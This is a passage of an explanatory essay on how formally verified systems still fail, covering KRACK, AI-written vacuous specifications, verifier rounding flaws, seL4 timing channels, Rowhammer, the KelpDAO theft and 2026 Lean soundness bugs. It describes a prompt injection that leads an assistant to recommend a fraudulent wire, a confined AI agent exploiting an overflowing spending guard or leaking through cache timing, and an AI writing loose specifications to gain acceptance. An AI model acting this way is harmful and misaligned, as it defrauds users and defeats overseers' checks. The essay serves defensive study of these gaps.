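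A similar failure had already happened to WPA2, the protocol that has protected most Wi-Fi networks since the 2000s. In its *four-way handshake*, a device and a router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key, which an encryption scheme then uses to protect each packet of data. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) formally proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Other researchers had proved the encryption scheme secure, provided that it never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

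That condition matters because the scheme hides each message *m* by combining it with a string of bits *k*, which it computes from the key and the packet number. The combination, written ⊕, gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If two packets have the same key and number, they also have the same *k*, and an eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets gets

$$(m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2.$$

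The secret *k* has cancelled out, so an eavesdropper who knows or guesses one message can read the other.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, which forces a device to repeat its packet numbers. Vanhoef calls the idea "rather trivial in hindsight" in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The device installs the key when the third handshake message arrives, and sends the fourth to confirm. An attacker between the device and the router blocks the fourth message, so the router receives no confirmation and sends the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key, which resets its packet counter, so it reuses old numbers. Every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some version of the attack.

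KRACK didn't contradict the 2005 proof, since the attacker never learns the key and can't impersonate either side during the handshake. But, as Vanhoef points out, the proof did not model when a device should install the key, so it didn't limit how often the device could install it. This was both a specification gap, because the proved properties did not forbid resetting the counter, and a model gap, because a model without a key-installation step can't include a rule about installing keys.

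Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) traces the failure to the connection between the handshake and the encryption. Researchers had studied each part closely, but apparently nobody had looked closely at how they worked together. The condition that failed was already known, because the encryption proof depended on it. Balancer's programmers had likewise written down when their rounding would stop being harmless. In both cases, nobody had to prove that the rest of the system met the stated condition.

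The verification company Galois defended the proofs in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, which compares the search for flaws to pressing bubbles out from under an adhesive sheet. Someone who smooths one area completely, rather than poking at random, can tell the next person to work elsewhere. On this view, the 2005 proof showed which area was clear, and a careful reader could have used it to decide where to look next. An attacker could use the proof the same way. Galois also admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure", which discourages others from looking for flaws.

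### Specifications written by AI

AI systems now write many specifications as well as programs and proofs. Such a specification usually includes a *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of the program's result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak postcondition can let a wrong program pass verification. Its example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes with a valid proof, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

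In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such defects are. They had five AI models, in four software set-ups, write specifications and proofs for 762 small programming tasks in Rust. The verifier, Verus, accepted about half of the 13,716 results. The researchers then checked whether each of 7,081 accepted specifications ruled anything out, tried it on concrete inputs and outputs, and used Verus to try to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3 per cent passed all three checks.

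The other 57.7 per cent would not necessarily help an attacker. The only evidence against more than half of the specifications that failed a check was a failed attempt to prove equivalence, which may reflect the limits of the verifier. The concrete tests, which usually supply a counterexample, rejected 23.6 per cent. A specification can also differ from the reference by being stricter, which gives an attacker no extra freedom. Verus proved that 69.4 per cent of the accepted specifications were at least as strong as the reference, so at most about three in ten were weaker in some respect.

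The researchers flagged 104 specifications, or about 1.5 per cent, that ruled out nothing. A loose specification can look sensible. In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The AI-written specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the specification allows the answer [9].

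The verifier's acceptance rate is also a poor guide to which model writes better specifications. In the same set-up, Verus's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick on the tasks Wang and colleagues could compare, yet the two models' specifications matched the references about equally often. These models are weaker than the best current ones, which may make fewer mistakes.

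Vempaty and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repeat a published method for generating verified programs. The verifier Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The main reason is probably that the example in the method's prompt has none either. The experiment therefore reveals little about how well the model can write specifications, but it shows that a high verification rate is possible even when most of the programs don't specify what their results must be.

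In a second experiment, the same researchers required every component to have a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. Of the fully verified programs, 11.5 per cent on one set of tasks and 14.8 per cent on another still failed hidden tests, though faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some of these failures. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the tests on the second set, only 40.7 per cent had specifications that passed a stricter comparison with the intended behaviour. For the rest, the proofs were weaker evidence of correctness than they appeared.

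A program can also satisfy its specification only because the specification describes what the code does instead of what it should do. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested AI models on C programs. The specifications passed verification most often when the model was given only the code, and least often when it was given the written requirements and the function's interface. GPT-5.5 did best, with 183 of 500 specifications verified from code alone. If the code contains a mistake, a specification written from it may describe the mistake as correct behaviour, and the proof will still succeed.

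All of these studies measured ordinary errors. An AI system whose training rewards acceptance would have a reason to write loose specifications, because they are easier to prove.

### What a search can find

A proof shows that the modelled system has no run that the specification forbids. The attacker therefore looks for a harmful run that the specification allows, and the proof is no evidence that there isn't one.

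Outside *F*, an attacker's skill matters as much as it does against a system with no proof. Ordinary traders had no reason to drain a Balancer pool to 18 units, and honest buyers had no reason to overflow the eight-bit guard, but an attacker looks for such cases.

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant reads news and drafts emails for a manager to approve. An attacker publishes a news item containing a hidden instruction to recommend that the client wire money to a certain account. The assistant drafts the email, the busy manager sends it, and the client pays. The assistant used only the tool it was supposed to use. Nobody had written a rule that text from news sources may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations for action, though Kumar and Jha argue that the firm could have expressed and enforced one.

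Enforcing it would be harder than they suggest, because a program would have to decide what counts as a recommendation. "Other clients are moving their funds to this bank" might count as one. The firm could more easily enforce a cruder rule, such as a ban on account numbers in any draft based on outside news, but an attacker could put a telephone number in the email instead.

The argument requires a harmful run that the specification allows and the system can perform, and sometimes none exists. Suppose a program must sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Each input then has only one acceptable output, so an attacker can't return a wrong answer and still obey the specification. Without the second requirement, the program could return an empty list and still meet the specification.

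### Saying what must happen

The sorting example suggests a reply to the argument. If a specification states what the system must do, every departure is a violation, including those nobody thought of. As noted earlier, a specification can rule out code injection this way without mentioning it. For Balancer, an engineer could require the pool to charge at least the exact price for every swap. The attack would break that rule, even though the rule does not mention rounding or tiny pools.

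An exact specification helps only if its author asked for the right thing. The two-account guard does exactly what the laboratory specified. WPA2 is a more serious example, because the Wi-Fi standard required devices to accept a repeated third message and install the key again. A device proven to follow the standard would have been vulnerable. Vanhoef notes that Windows and iOS resisted the attack on the four-way handshake because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message. They were still vulnerable to a related attack on the key for group traffic.

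### Rules that connect operations

Another response is to prove how operations relate to one another. Certora's round-trip property compares only what a trader has before and after two swaps, so it doesn't require a theory of the correct price. Certora proved a form of this property for Balancer's third version, which did not have the rounding error. The real program was too complex for Certora's prover, so the company used a simplified pool. It acknowledges that the property does not rule out every exploit.

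A round-trip rule doesn't prevent a trader from profiting through a longer sequence of trades. Suppose tokens A and B trade one for one, B and C trade one for one, and A and C trade two for one. Swapping any token for another and back returns exactly the starting amount, but a trader who swaps one A for B, then B for C, then C for A ends up with two A. Trail of Bits similarly considers the industry's usual rule, that rounding must favour the exchange, too weak to catch errors that appear only over several operations.

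The share-value property is stronger because it is an invariant, so it covers sequences of any length. But the value is hard to define. A pool holds several tokens, so the engineer needs exchange rates to add them up, and the strength of the proof depends on how accurate those rates are.

### Testing a specification before an attacker does

Defenders can also check that a specification excludes something. The simplest test is to look for a postcondition that is always true. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a statement that a list's length is at least zero, which holds whether the program is right or wrong. Vempaty and colleagues automated a related check that rejects any program whose postconditions never refer to the separate specification. It takes less than a hundredth of a second per component, but it rejects some good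 specifications and accepts some bad ones. A test of this kind could have caught the empty field that Moon and Varshney found.

*Mutation testing* goes further by deliberately damaging the program and checking whether it now violates the specification. If it doesn't, the specification doesn't cover what the tester damaged. On Balancer, a tester could have changed the direction of rounding. Both of the properties proved in 2022 would still have held, since neither depends on price, and that would have revealed the gap in the specification. However, many changes to a program are harmless, so someone has to review the ones that don't violate the specification. Mutating the two-account guard would not help much, because the laboratory's mistake is about who can open accounts.

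Wang and colleagues altered 943 specifications in known ways, making some stricter and others looser, to check whether their concrete test cases would detect the changes. The cases detected 81.8 per cent of them. Most of the looser specifications that escaped detection did so because no case depended on the missing clause. In one task, an altered specification allowed an input of size zero, but every invalid input in the test set also broke another rule, so the specification still rejected them all.

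The most direct method is to attack the system before anyone relies on it. Trail of Bits did this to Balancer in April 2021 with a *fuzzer*, a program that tries large numbers of generated inputs, and found several rounding errors. But someone still has to judge whether a flaw matters, and a loss of less than one unit looks harmless. A defender can avoid this problem by having the fuzzer search, as an attacker would, for any sequence of trades that leaves the trader richer at the pool's expense, rather than check whether each calculation rounds in the right direction. A successful search gives the engineer a missing property to prove, though a search that finds nothing shows only that the system passed those tests.

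### Does the list of missing properties ever close?

The history of WPA2 suggests that the list can stay incomplete for a long time. After KRACK, Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first model detailed enough to show the KRACK attacks. The model covers key installation, encryption and a power-saving mode that attackers could abuse. They proved that a later set of countermeasures keeps the keys secret and the handshake authentic against every attack the model can express.

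That proof covers far more than the 2005 one, but it did not cover every attack. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) extended an earlier model, which already showed KRACK, by letting the attacker guess weak passwords. The extended model also showed the PMKID attack, in which an attacker captures a value derived from the Wi-Fi password and tests guesses against it offline. *What a Mesh* (2026), the first formal verification of the authentication method in the successor protocol, WPA3, found previously unrecognised vulnerabilities in the standard.

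Each of these proofs rules out only certain harms by a certain attacker. It doesn't cover an attacker with an added power, such as guessing passwords, or a harm that was left out of the specification. No proof can show that people have named every harm they care about. Even specifications that researchers treat as correct have gaps. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them. Twenty of those left out a guarantee. One described a program that finds the smallest number in a list but did not require the result to be in the list. All 11 accepted AI-written specifications for that task included this requirement.

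For some harms, though, a short list is enough. If all payments come from one bank account and the specification allows no more than 100 to leave it, the laboratory can lose at most 100. It doesn't matter who opens accounts, how many the agent opens or how it divides its requests, because the rule applies directly to the money the laboratory wants to protect. But if the laboratory also cares what the agent buys, it needs another rule, and "nothing dangerous" is much harder to write as a formula than "no more than 100".

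## Can an attacker use the difference between the model and the running system?

If the spending guard stores its numbers in eight bits, an agent that has already spent 100 can still get a request for 200 approved, because the sum wraps round to 44.

An agent that understands the arithmetic can do better still. The eight-bit guard follows the rule

$$s' = \begin{cases} (s + r) \bmod 256 & \text{if } (s + r) \bmod 256 \le 100,\\ s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

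where "mod 256" means the remainder after dividing by 256. When *s* is 100 and the agent requests 156, the sum is 256 and the machine stores 0. The guard pays out the 156, and its record is back where it started. The agent can now spend another 100, then another 156, and go on until the account is empty.

The running system no longer behaves as the model does, which breaks the third of the four links between an accepted proof and an avoided harm. But correcting the model alone would not expose the bug, because the stored number *s* still never exceeds 100. As with the guard that an odd label could reset, the engineer would also need the stronger specification, which limits the payments themselves.

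The engineer can fix the guard by making it approve a request only if *r* ≤ 100 − *s*. Since *s* is at most 100, the subtraction cannot wrap. If the guard approves, then *s* + *r* is at most 100, so the addition cannot wrap either. The engineer has now proved, rather than assumed, that the eight-bit guard gives the same answers as the whole-number model. The engineer still assumes that the guard and the bank read the same request. If the agent writes 300 and the guard keeps only the last eight bits, the guard can approve 44 while the bank pays 300.

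### Two bugs beside a proved program

The same arithmetic caused trouble in 2026 for lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents translated into Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent. The experimenter first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

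It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside it. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. That code uses the size given in an archive's header without checking it. If the header of a 156-byte file gives a size of several exabytes, the program tries to allocate more memory than the machine has and crashes. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual file.

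The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory, computing the sum in 64 bits. If *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then copies data into the 23-byte space as though it had room for *n* bytes, causing a buffer overflow. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug.

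The archive reader had no specification, and the runtime was part of the trusted base but had a bug. An attacker could reach both bugs with one small file because both depended on the same unchecked size. A verified archive reader that rejected impossible sizes would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but would not have protected other Lean programs from the runtime bug.

One night of fuzzing can't show that the verified code has no memory errors. Still, the result agrees with tests of the CompCert compiler, where the bugs researchers found were also in the unverified parts.

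### Neural networks that behave differently on different machines

For neural networks, rounding causes more trouble than overflow. A *network verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a trained network has some property for every input in a range, usually that small changes to an image cannot change the label the network gives it. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for the correct label on image *x*, minus its highest score for any other label. The verifier must show that *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every *x* within a set distance of the original image.

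The network in that statement calculates with exact real numbers. The network that people run uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The usual 64-bit format has no way to write 2<sup>53</sup> + 1, so the machine rounds it to 2<sup>53</sup>. As a result,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

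The order of the additions changes the answer, and that order depends on the chip, the software library and how many images the program handles at once. On machines that do many additions in parallel, the order can vary from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if whatever it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if whatever it proves is true of the network as it runs. They prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even for a program that only adds up its inputs. Many verifiers track a lower and an upper limit through each addition and widen the gap between them to allow for rounding. The exact sum always lies between these limits, but if the machine may add in any order, some inputs can produce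 a result outside them. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds.

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a network that reads handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. An altered network labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly under some conditions and only 0.11 per cent under others. For one of the networks, on one set-up, processing one image at a time instead of ten caused the change.

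They gave the altered networks to eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, so there were ten set-ups in all. A set-up succeeded if it never certified an altered network as robust on any of 100 test images.

| What the hidden behaviour depended on | Set-ups that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
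| Order of additions, easiest to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 |

None of the verifiers was practically sound, and Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the third row to luck. The last row is weaker evidence of danger than the others, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments where they ran it. Some order of additions does trigger the bad behaviour, but they did not see a machine use that order.

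The attacker in this study supplies the network and knows something about the machine that will run it, like a contractor who delivers a model together with a certificate. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already studied a weaker attacker, who can choose only the inputs. They took ordinary trained networks and adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier, MIPVerify, would only just certify them. For each of five ways of running the networks, they then found slightly changed images that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had certified that no such images existed. These images violate the guarantee, but the attacker has to start from a borderline image, whereas the supplier in the later study could make the network misbehave on almost every input.

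A verifier can be practically sound if the operator fixes the precision and order of every operation and the verifier follows them exactly. Covering all possible orders seems to take far more computation. Szász and colleagues suspect that even finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method handles large cases in reasonable time. Jia and Rinard suggest using networks that calculate with small integers instead. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, but the engineer has to rule out the kind of overflow that defeated the guard.

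### Secrets that leak through time

The proofs about seL4, the verified core (or kernel) of an operating system, reach much closer to the hardware, and on some processors they extend to the machine code. Below that, seL4's developers assume that the hardware behaves as their model describes. For example, they leave out the details of *caches*, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data, and assume that the kernel manages them correctly. They also assume that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Many devices can access memory without going through the processor, so anyone who wants to keep the guarantee must also verify those devices' drivers.

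seL4's confidentiality theorem compares two runs of the system that are identical except for a secret that one program holds. If another program cannot tell the two runs apart, the secret has not leaked. But the model has no clock, so two runs that differ only in how long they take count as the same. The developers acknowledge that the model omits some ways for information to escape and that the theorem does not cover them.

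An attacker can use a cache to pass a message between two programs through timing alone, without either program touching the other's memory. Suppose the kernel forbids program T to communicate with program S. T might be an AI agent that the kernel is there to confine, and S a program with network access. S first fills the cache with its own data. When T's turn comes, it reads a lot of memory to send a 1, or does nothing to send a 0. Then S reads its data again and times the reads. If they are slow, T must have pushed the data out of the cache, so the message was 1.

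Leaks of this kind don't always need an accomplice. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a program that reads an entry in a list only after checking that the entry exists. Before January 2018, an engineer might have proved from a model of the cache that this program could affect only certain parts of it, and relied on the result. Then researchers published the Spectre attack, which exploits the way many processors guess how a check will turn out and start the read early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the read has already changed the cache. The program and the chip hadn't changed, but people now knew that the model left out the effect of these early reads.

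### Putting time into the model

In 2019 Ge and colleagues proposed *time protection* to close this gap in seL4. The operating system gives each program its own part of the large caches. Whenever it switches programs, it wipes the small caches, then waits until a fixed time so that the length of the wipe reveals nothing. The x86 and Arm processors they tested had some hidden state that no instruction could wipe. Other researchers later added a suitable instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor. It needed only 0.4 per cent more silicon, and they found that it closed every known timing channel of this kind on that processor.

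In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) set out to prove that time protection works. Their main obstacle was that only the manufacturer knows exactly when and in what order a modern processor accesses memory. They avoided this problem by recording every address a program might touch and reasoning about all possible sequences of accesses to those addresses. If all the addresses lie in the program's own part of memory, the sequence makes no difference to other programs.

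The theorem guarantees that no program can learn anything about another through these timing channels, provided that the kernel's model tracks the addresses correctly and the hardware wipes and waits as specified. It applies to a single-core machine and to programs that are not allowed to communicate with each other at all.

The attempt at a proof exposed a flaw before the proof was finished. An earlier version of time protection read some shared kernel data into the cache at every switch, which was supposed to leave the cache in a known state. While trying to describe this step formally, Buckley and colleagues discovered that it doesn't work.

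Adding the new model to seL4's existing proofs has been slow. Those proofs run to more than a million lines and were not written to account for timing. Hundreds of the smaller results depend on certain operations leaving the system's state unchanged, which is no longer true once the state includes a list of touched addresses. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes the work as still under way.

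Programs that communicate are harder to protect. Suppose program S may send data to program T through a shared page of memory, but T may send nothing back. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) explains that when T reads the page, it changes how quickly S can access it afterwards, so S learns something about T. Among the possible fixes, copying the data is slow, reserving part of the cache for it wastes space, and reading the data in advance still leaks information. Sison's group is now using a processor whose cache the kernel can divide into parts and wipe one part at a time.

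There is also a gap between the kernel and the software that runs on it. Engineers who verified part of a library that runs on seL4 assumed that the kernel's operations behave as its reference manual describes. The kernel's proofs show that its code follows a formal specification, but Sison points out that nobody had proved this specification matches the manual. He and his colleagues have nearly completed such proofs for a few cases.

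### Memory that changes without a write

Unlike timing attacks, which only reveal secrets, the Rowhammer attack on ordinary memory chips changes data that the attacker has no permission to access. The chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware renews every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. A program that accesses one row hundreds of thousands of times between renewals can drain a neighbouring cell enough to flip its bit.

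*Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* (Berger and Naseredini, 2026) gives the example of a program that sets *x* to 1 and then adds 1 to *y* forever. Under any ordinary model of a programming language, *x* stays at 1. But if *x* and *y* are in adjacent rows of memory, the chance that *x* is still 1 falls with every addition. In the same way, an attacker may flip a bit in the tables that control which memory each program can use, and so gain access to all of it. The attack can work from a web page. seL4's theorems assume that memory changes only when something writes to it, so a successful attack on seL4 would not refute them.

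In the first study of Rowhammer, in 2014, 110 of 129 memory modules were vulnerable, and newer chips need fewer accesses before a bit flips. Yet in *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) knew of no case of a Rowhammer attack outside academic research. They examined 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks and found small samples, unrealistic scenarios and overestimates of what attackers can do. But most software has easier bugs to exploit, so the lack of known attacks is weaker evidence about an attacker who faces a verified kernel and has to find another way in.

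Berger and Naseredini add Rowhammer to the model by letting every read or write flip nearby bits with some probability. A known defence keeps important data so far apart that accessing one item cannot disturb another. They prove in Lean that data protected this way behave exactly as they would without Rowhammer. The result holds for any flip probabilities, so nobody has to measure them.

The proof needs a limit on how far the disturbance can reach, and engineers can only estimate that limit by experiment. Attackers have extended it before with a technique called Half-Double, which combines accesses at different distances to flip bits beyond the immediately neighbouring rows. The defence also uses a lot of memory. In Berger and Naseredini's example, two empty rows separate each protected row from the next, so a machine that protected everything would store data in only about a third of its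 rows. Their theorem is about a small, idealised programming language, so someone would still have to connect it to a kernel such as seL4.

### A correct contract and a false message

On 18 April 2026, attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from a *bridge*, a system that lets users move tokens between blockchains. The bridge belonged to KelpDAO, a project that issues a digital token called rsETH. A program on the Ethereum blockchain held the tokens and released them when it received a message signed by an approved signing service. The bridge required a signature from only one such service, run by LayerZero, the company that built the bridge's messaging system.

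LayerZero's report traces the theft to 6 March, when the attackers tricked one of the company's developers and gained access to its systems. They altered two of the servers that send the signing service data about activity on the blockchains. These servers sent correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools and false data to the signing service. The attackers then overwhelmed an outside source of the same data, which left the service with only the two altered servers. The service then signed a forged message, and the program on Ethereum released the tokens.

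The program did what its designers intended. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, notes that nobody found a vulnerability in KelpDAO's code. An engineer could have proved that the program releases tokens only in response to a properly signed message, and the proof would have held throughout the theft. The signing service also worked normally, but it was acting on false data from the servers.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a wider formal model would have exposed the danger. The company sells such modelling and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound within its limits. The number of required signatures was a setting, and KelpDAO's audit covered only code. A model that included the signing service, and allowed it to sign false messages, would have shown that one false signature could release everything the bridge held, then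 $1.07 billion. KelpDAO could then have required more signatures or limited how much could leave the bridge at once.

More signatures help only if the services fail independently. Two services that relied on the same altered servers would both have signed, so the model would have to include the servers and perhaps the developer whom the attackers deceived.

Each company blamed the other for the setting. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) attributed the theft directly to KelpDAO's choice of a single signing service. KelpDAO replied that the setting was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). LayerZero has since rebuilt the affected systems and no longer lets its service be the only required signer, but it did not change the code on the blockchain.

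In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, too, AI agents found a path that the safeguards around them did not cover. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in June.

### Modelling each gap in turn

Defenders can reply that all of these gaps can be closed. Engineers can add eight-bit arithmetic to the guard's model, cache behaviour to seL4's and a dishonest signer to KelpDAO's. seL4's developers believe they could, in theory, eliminate every assumption on their list by extending the proofs, although the proofs would always rest on some assumptions about the physical world.

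The reply is stronger than it may appear. For a rule such as "the total never exceeds 100", the model only has to allow everything the real system *can* do, without predicting what it will do. Buckley and colleagues don't know the order of memory accesses, so they allow every order. Berger and Naseredini allow any probability of a flipped bit, much as the guard's proof allows any request. An attacker then has to find behaviour outside the deliberately wide range that the model allows.

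Leaving behaviour open in a model is riskier when the aim is to keep a secret. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a random number but whose specification requires only an integer. A version that returns a secret password, stored as an integer, meets that specification because any integer is allowed. Proofs of secrecy therefore need extra care over what the model leaves open, which is one reason adding time to seL4 has taken so long.

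Someone also has to check that the model allows everything the real processor can do. Murray and van Oorschot examined a formal model of an Arm processor, about 7,000 lines long. Arm's manual defines the result of some instructions only as unknown and allows it to vary from moment to moment, but the model represents every such result by the same fixed value. An engineer could therefore prove that one of these instructions always gives the same result, which need not be true of any real chip. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that the discrepancy affects the proofs researchers built the model for, but finding it took a careful reading of the definitions.

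Operators must also accept restrictions to keep a proof valid. The time-protection theorem as it stands applies only if the operator uses a suitable processor, runs a single core and forbids communication between protected programs. To keep a network verifier's result valid, the operator may have to give up reordering additions, which helps make modern hardware fast. Murray and van Oorschot warn that such restrictions make proofs an "especially brittle form of assurance". An operator who switches on a second core for speed may see no change in how the system behaves, even though the theorem no longer applies.

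Even a completed proof of time protection would leave other channels open. A computer's power use, temperature, radio emissions and sound can reveal what it is doing. Buckley and colleagues exclude these from their model because an attacker generally has to be near the machine to measure them.

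## Can an attacker fool the proof checker?

Attacks on the running system leave the theorem true, but an attacker who also writes the proof can try to make the proof checker accept a false theorem. The laboratory could then receive an apparently valid certificate for a spending guard that approves every request.

### What the kernel checks

Most of Lean is untrusted software for building proofs. The user writes a few lines of instructions, and a large program called the *elaborator* expands them into a complete, step-by-step proof for the kernel to check.

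Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as data of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair (*a*, *b*), in which *a* proves A and *b* proves B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a short program that takes any such pair and returns (*b*, *a*). The kernel accepts this program because the first item it returns proves B and the second proves A. If a bug in the elaborator produced a program that returned (*a*, *b*) instead, the kernel would reject it because the first item would be a proof of A, not B.

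A mistake in the kernel, however, can let a false theorem through, and that theorem can then be used to prove others. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof. To derive another statement from False, Lean requires a separate argument for each way in which False could be true. There are no such ways, so no arguments are needed. If someone gets the kernel to accept a proof of False, they can therefore prove any statement, including that a guard with no limit never spends more than 100.

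If the kernel accepts any false theorem, an attacker can use it to prove False. For example, Lean defines 1 ≠ 2 as "if 1 = 2, then False", and this has an ordinary proof. If the kernel ever accepted a proof of 1 = 2, the attacker could combine the two proofs to prove False. People who test proof checkers therefore look for a proof of False, and call a bug that allows one a *soundness bug*.

### The bugs of 2026

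Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, but that may only be because few people were looking. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from an expert, found seven proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant, but none in Lean's official kernel. A proof of False was found in Lean's kernel in July.

The first bug involved *metaprogramming*. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof, which lets mathematicians define their own notation and automate tedious steps. These programs can also read and write files or tamper with Lean itself. *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) records that Lean's developers fixed this soundness bug on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program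 already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

Three days later Ramana Kumar, a co-author of a rival checker called Candle, published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

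The proof had exploited two unrelated bugs, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The official kernel left one part of a complicated data type unchecked. nanoda checked that part, but a different bug made it accept what the proof had put there. nanoda's bug was already public, and its developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

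Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more soundness bugs, first with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and later with OpenAI's internal models. Each search found three more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the first group, and its *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists the second. The table includes a third checker, lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself.

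| Fixed | What was wrong | What would have rejected the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel did not fully check one kind of definition | Checking again in a separate process |
| 28 July | The kernel left part of a data type unchecked | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 10 August | Three further mistakes | nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel's answers depended on which questions it had answered before | nanoda |
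| 21 August | The kernel skipped a check when it met a certain malformed expression | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | Any kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |

The last bug is the same mistake as in the eight-bit guard, but in a 32-bit counter. An OpenAI agent also wrote two different exploits for the first of the 21 August bugs, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). That version, released on 14 September, added further defensive checks.

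Another false proof, published in September, exploited compiled code rather than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the firm used GPT-5.6 to review code and found a function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Lean lets a proof's author choose to rely on compiled code, so the firm could derive a contradiction and, from that, Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed its usual blue check marks, but anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's assumptions would have seen an extra one about the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory error in about three hours and the remaining mismatch in five days.

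### Why the author's motives matter again

The spending guard's proof holds whatever the agent intends, but a soundness bug can make intentions matter, because most of these bugs are almost impossible to trigger by accident. Exploiting the Collatz bug, for example, required bypassing the elaborator and giving the kernel a definition the elaborator would have rejected. The Lean Language Reference describes the three bugs fixed on 21 August as relevant only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

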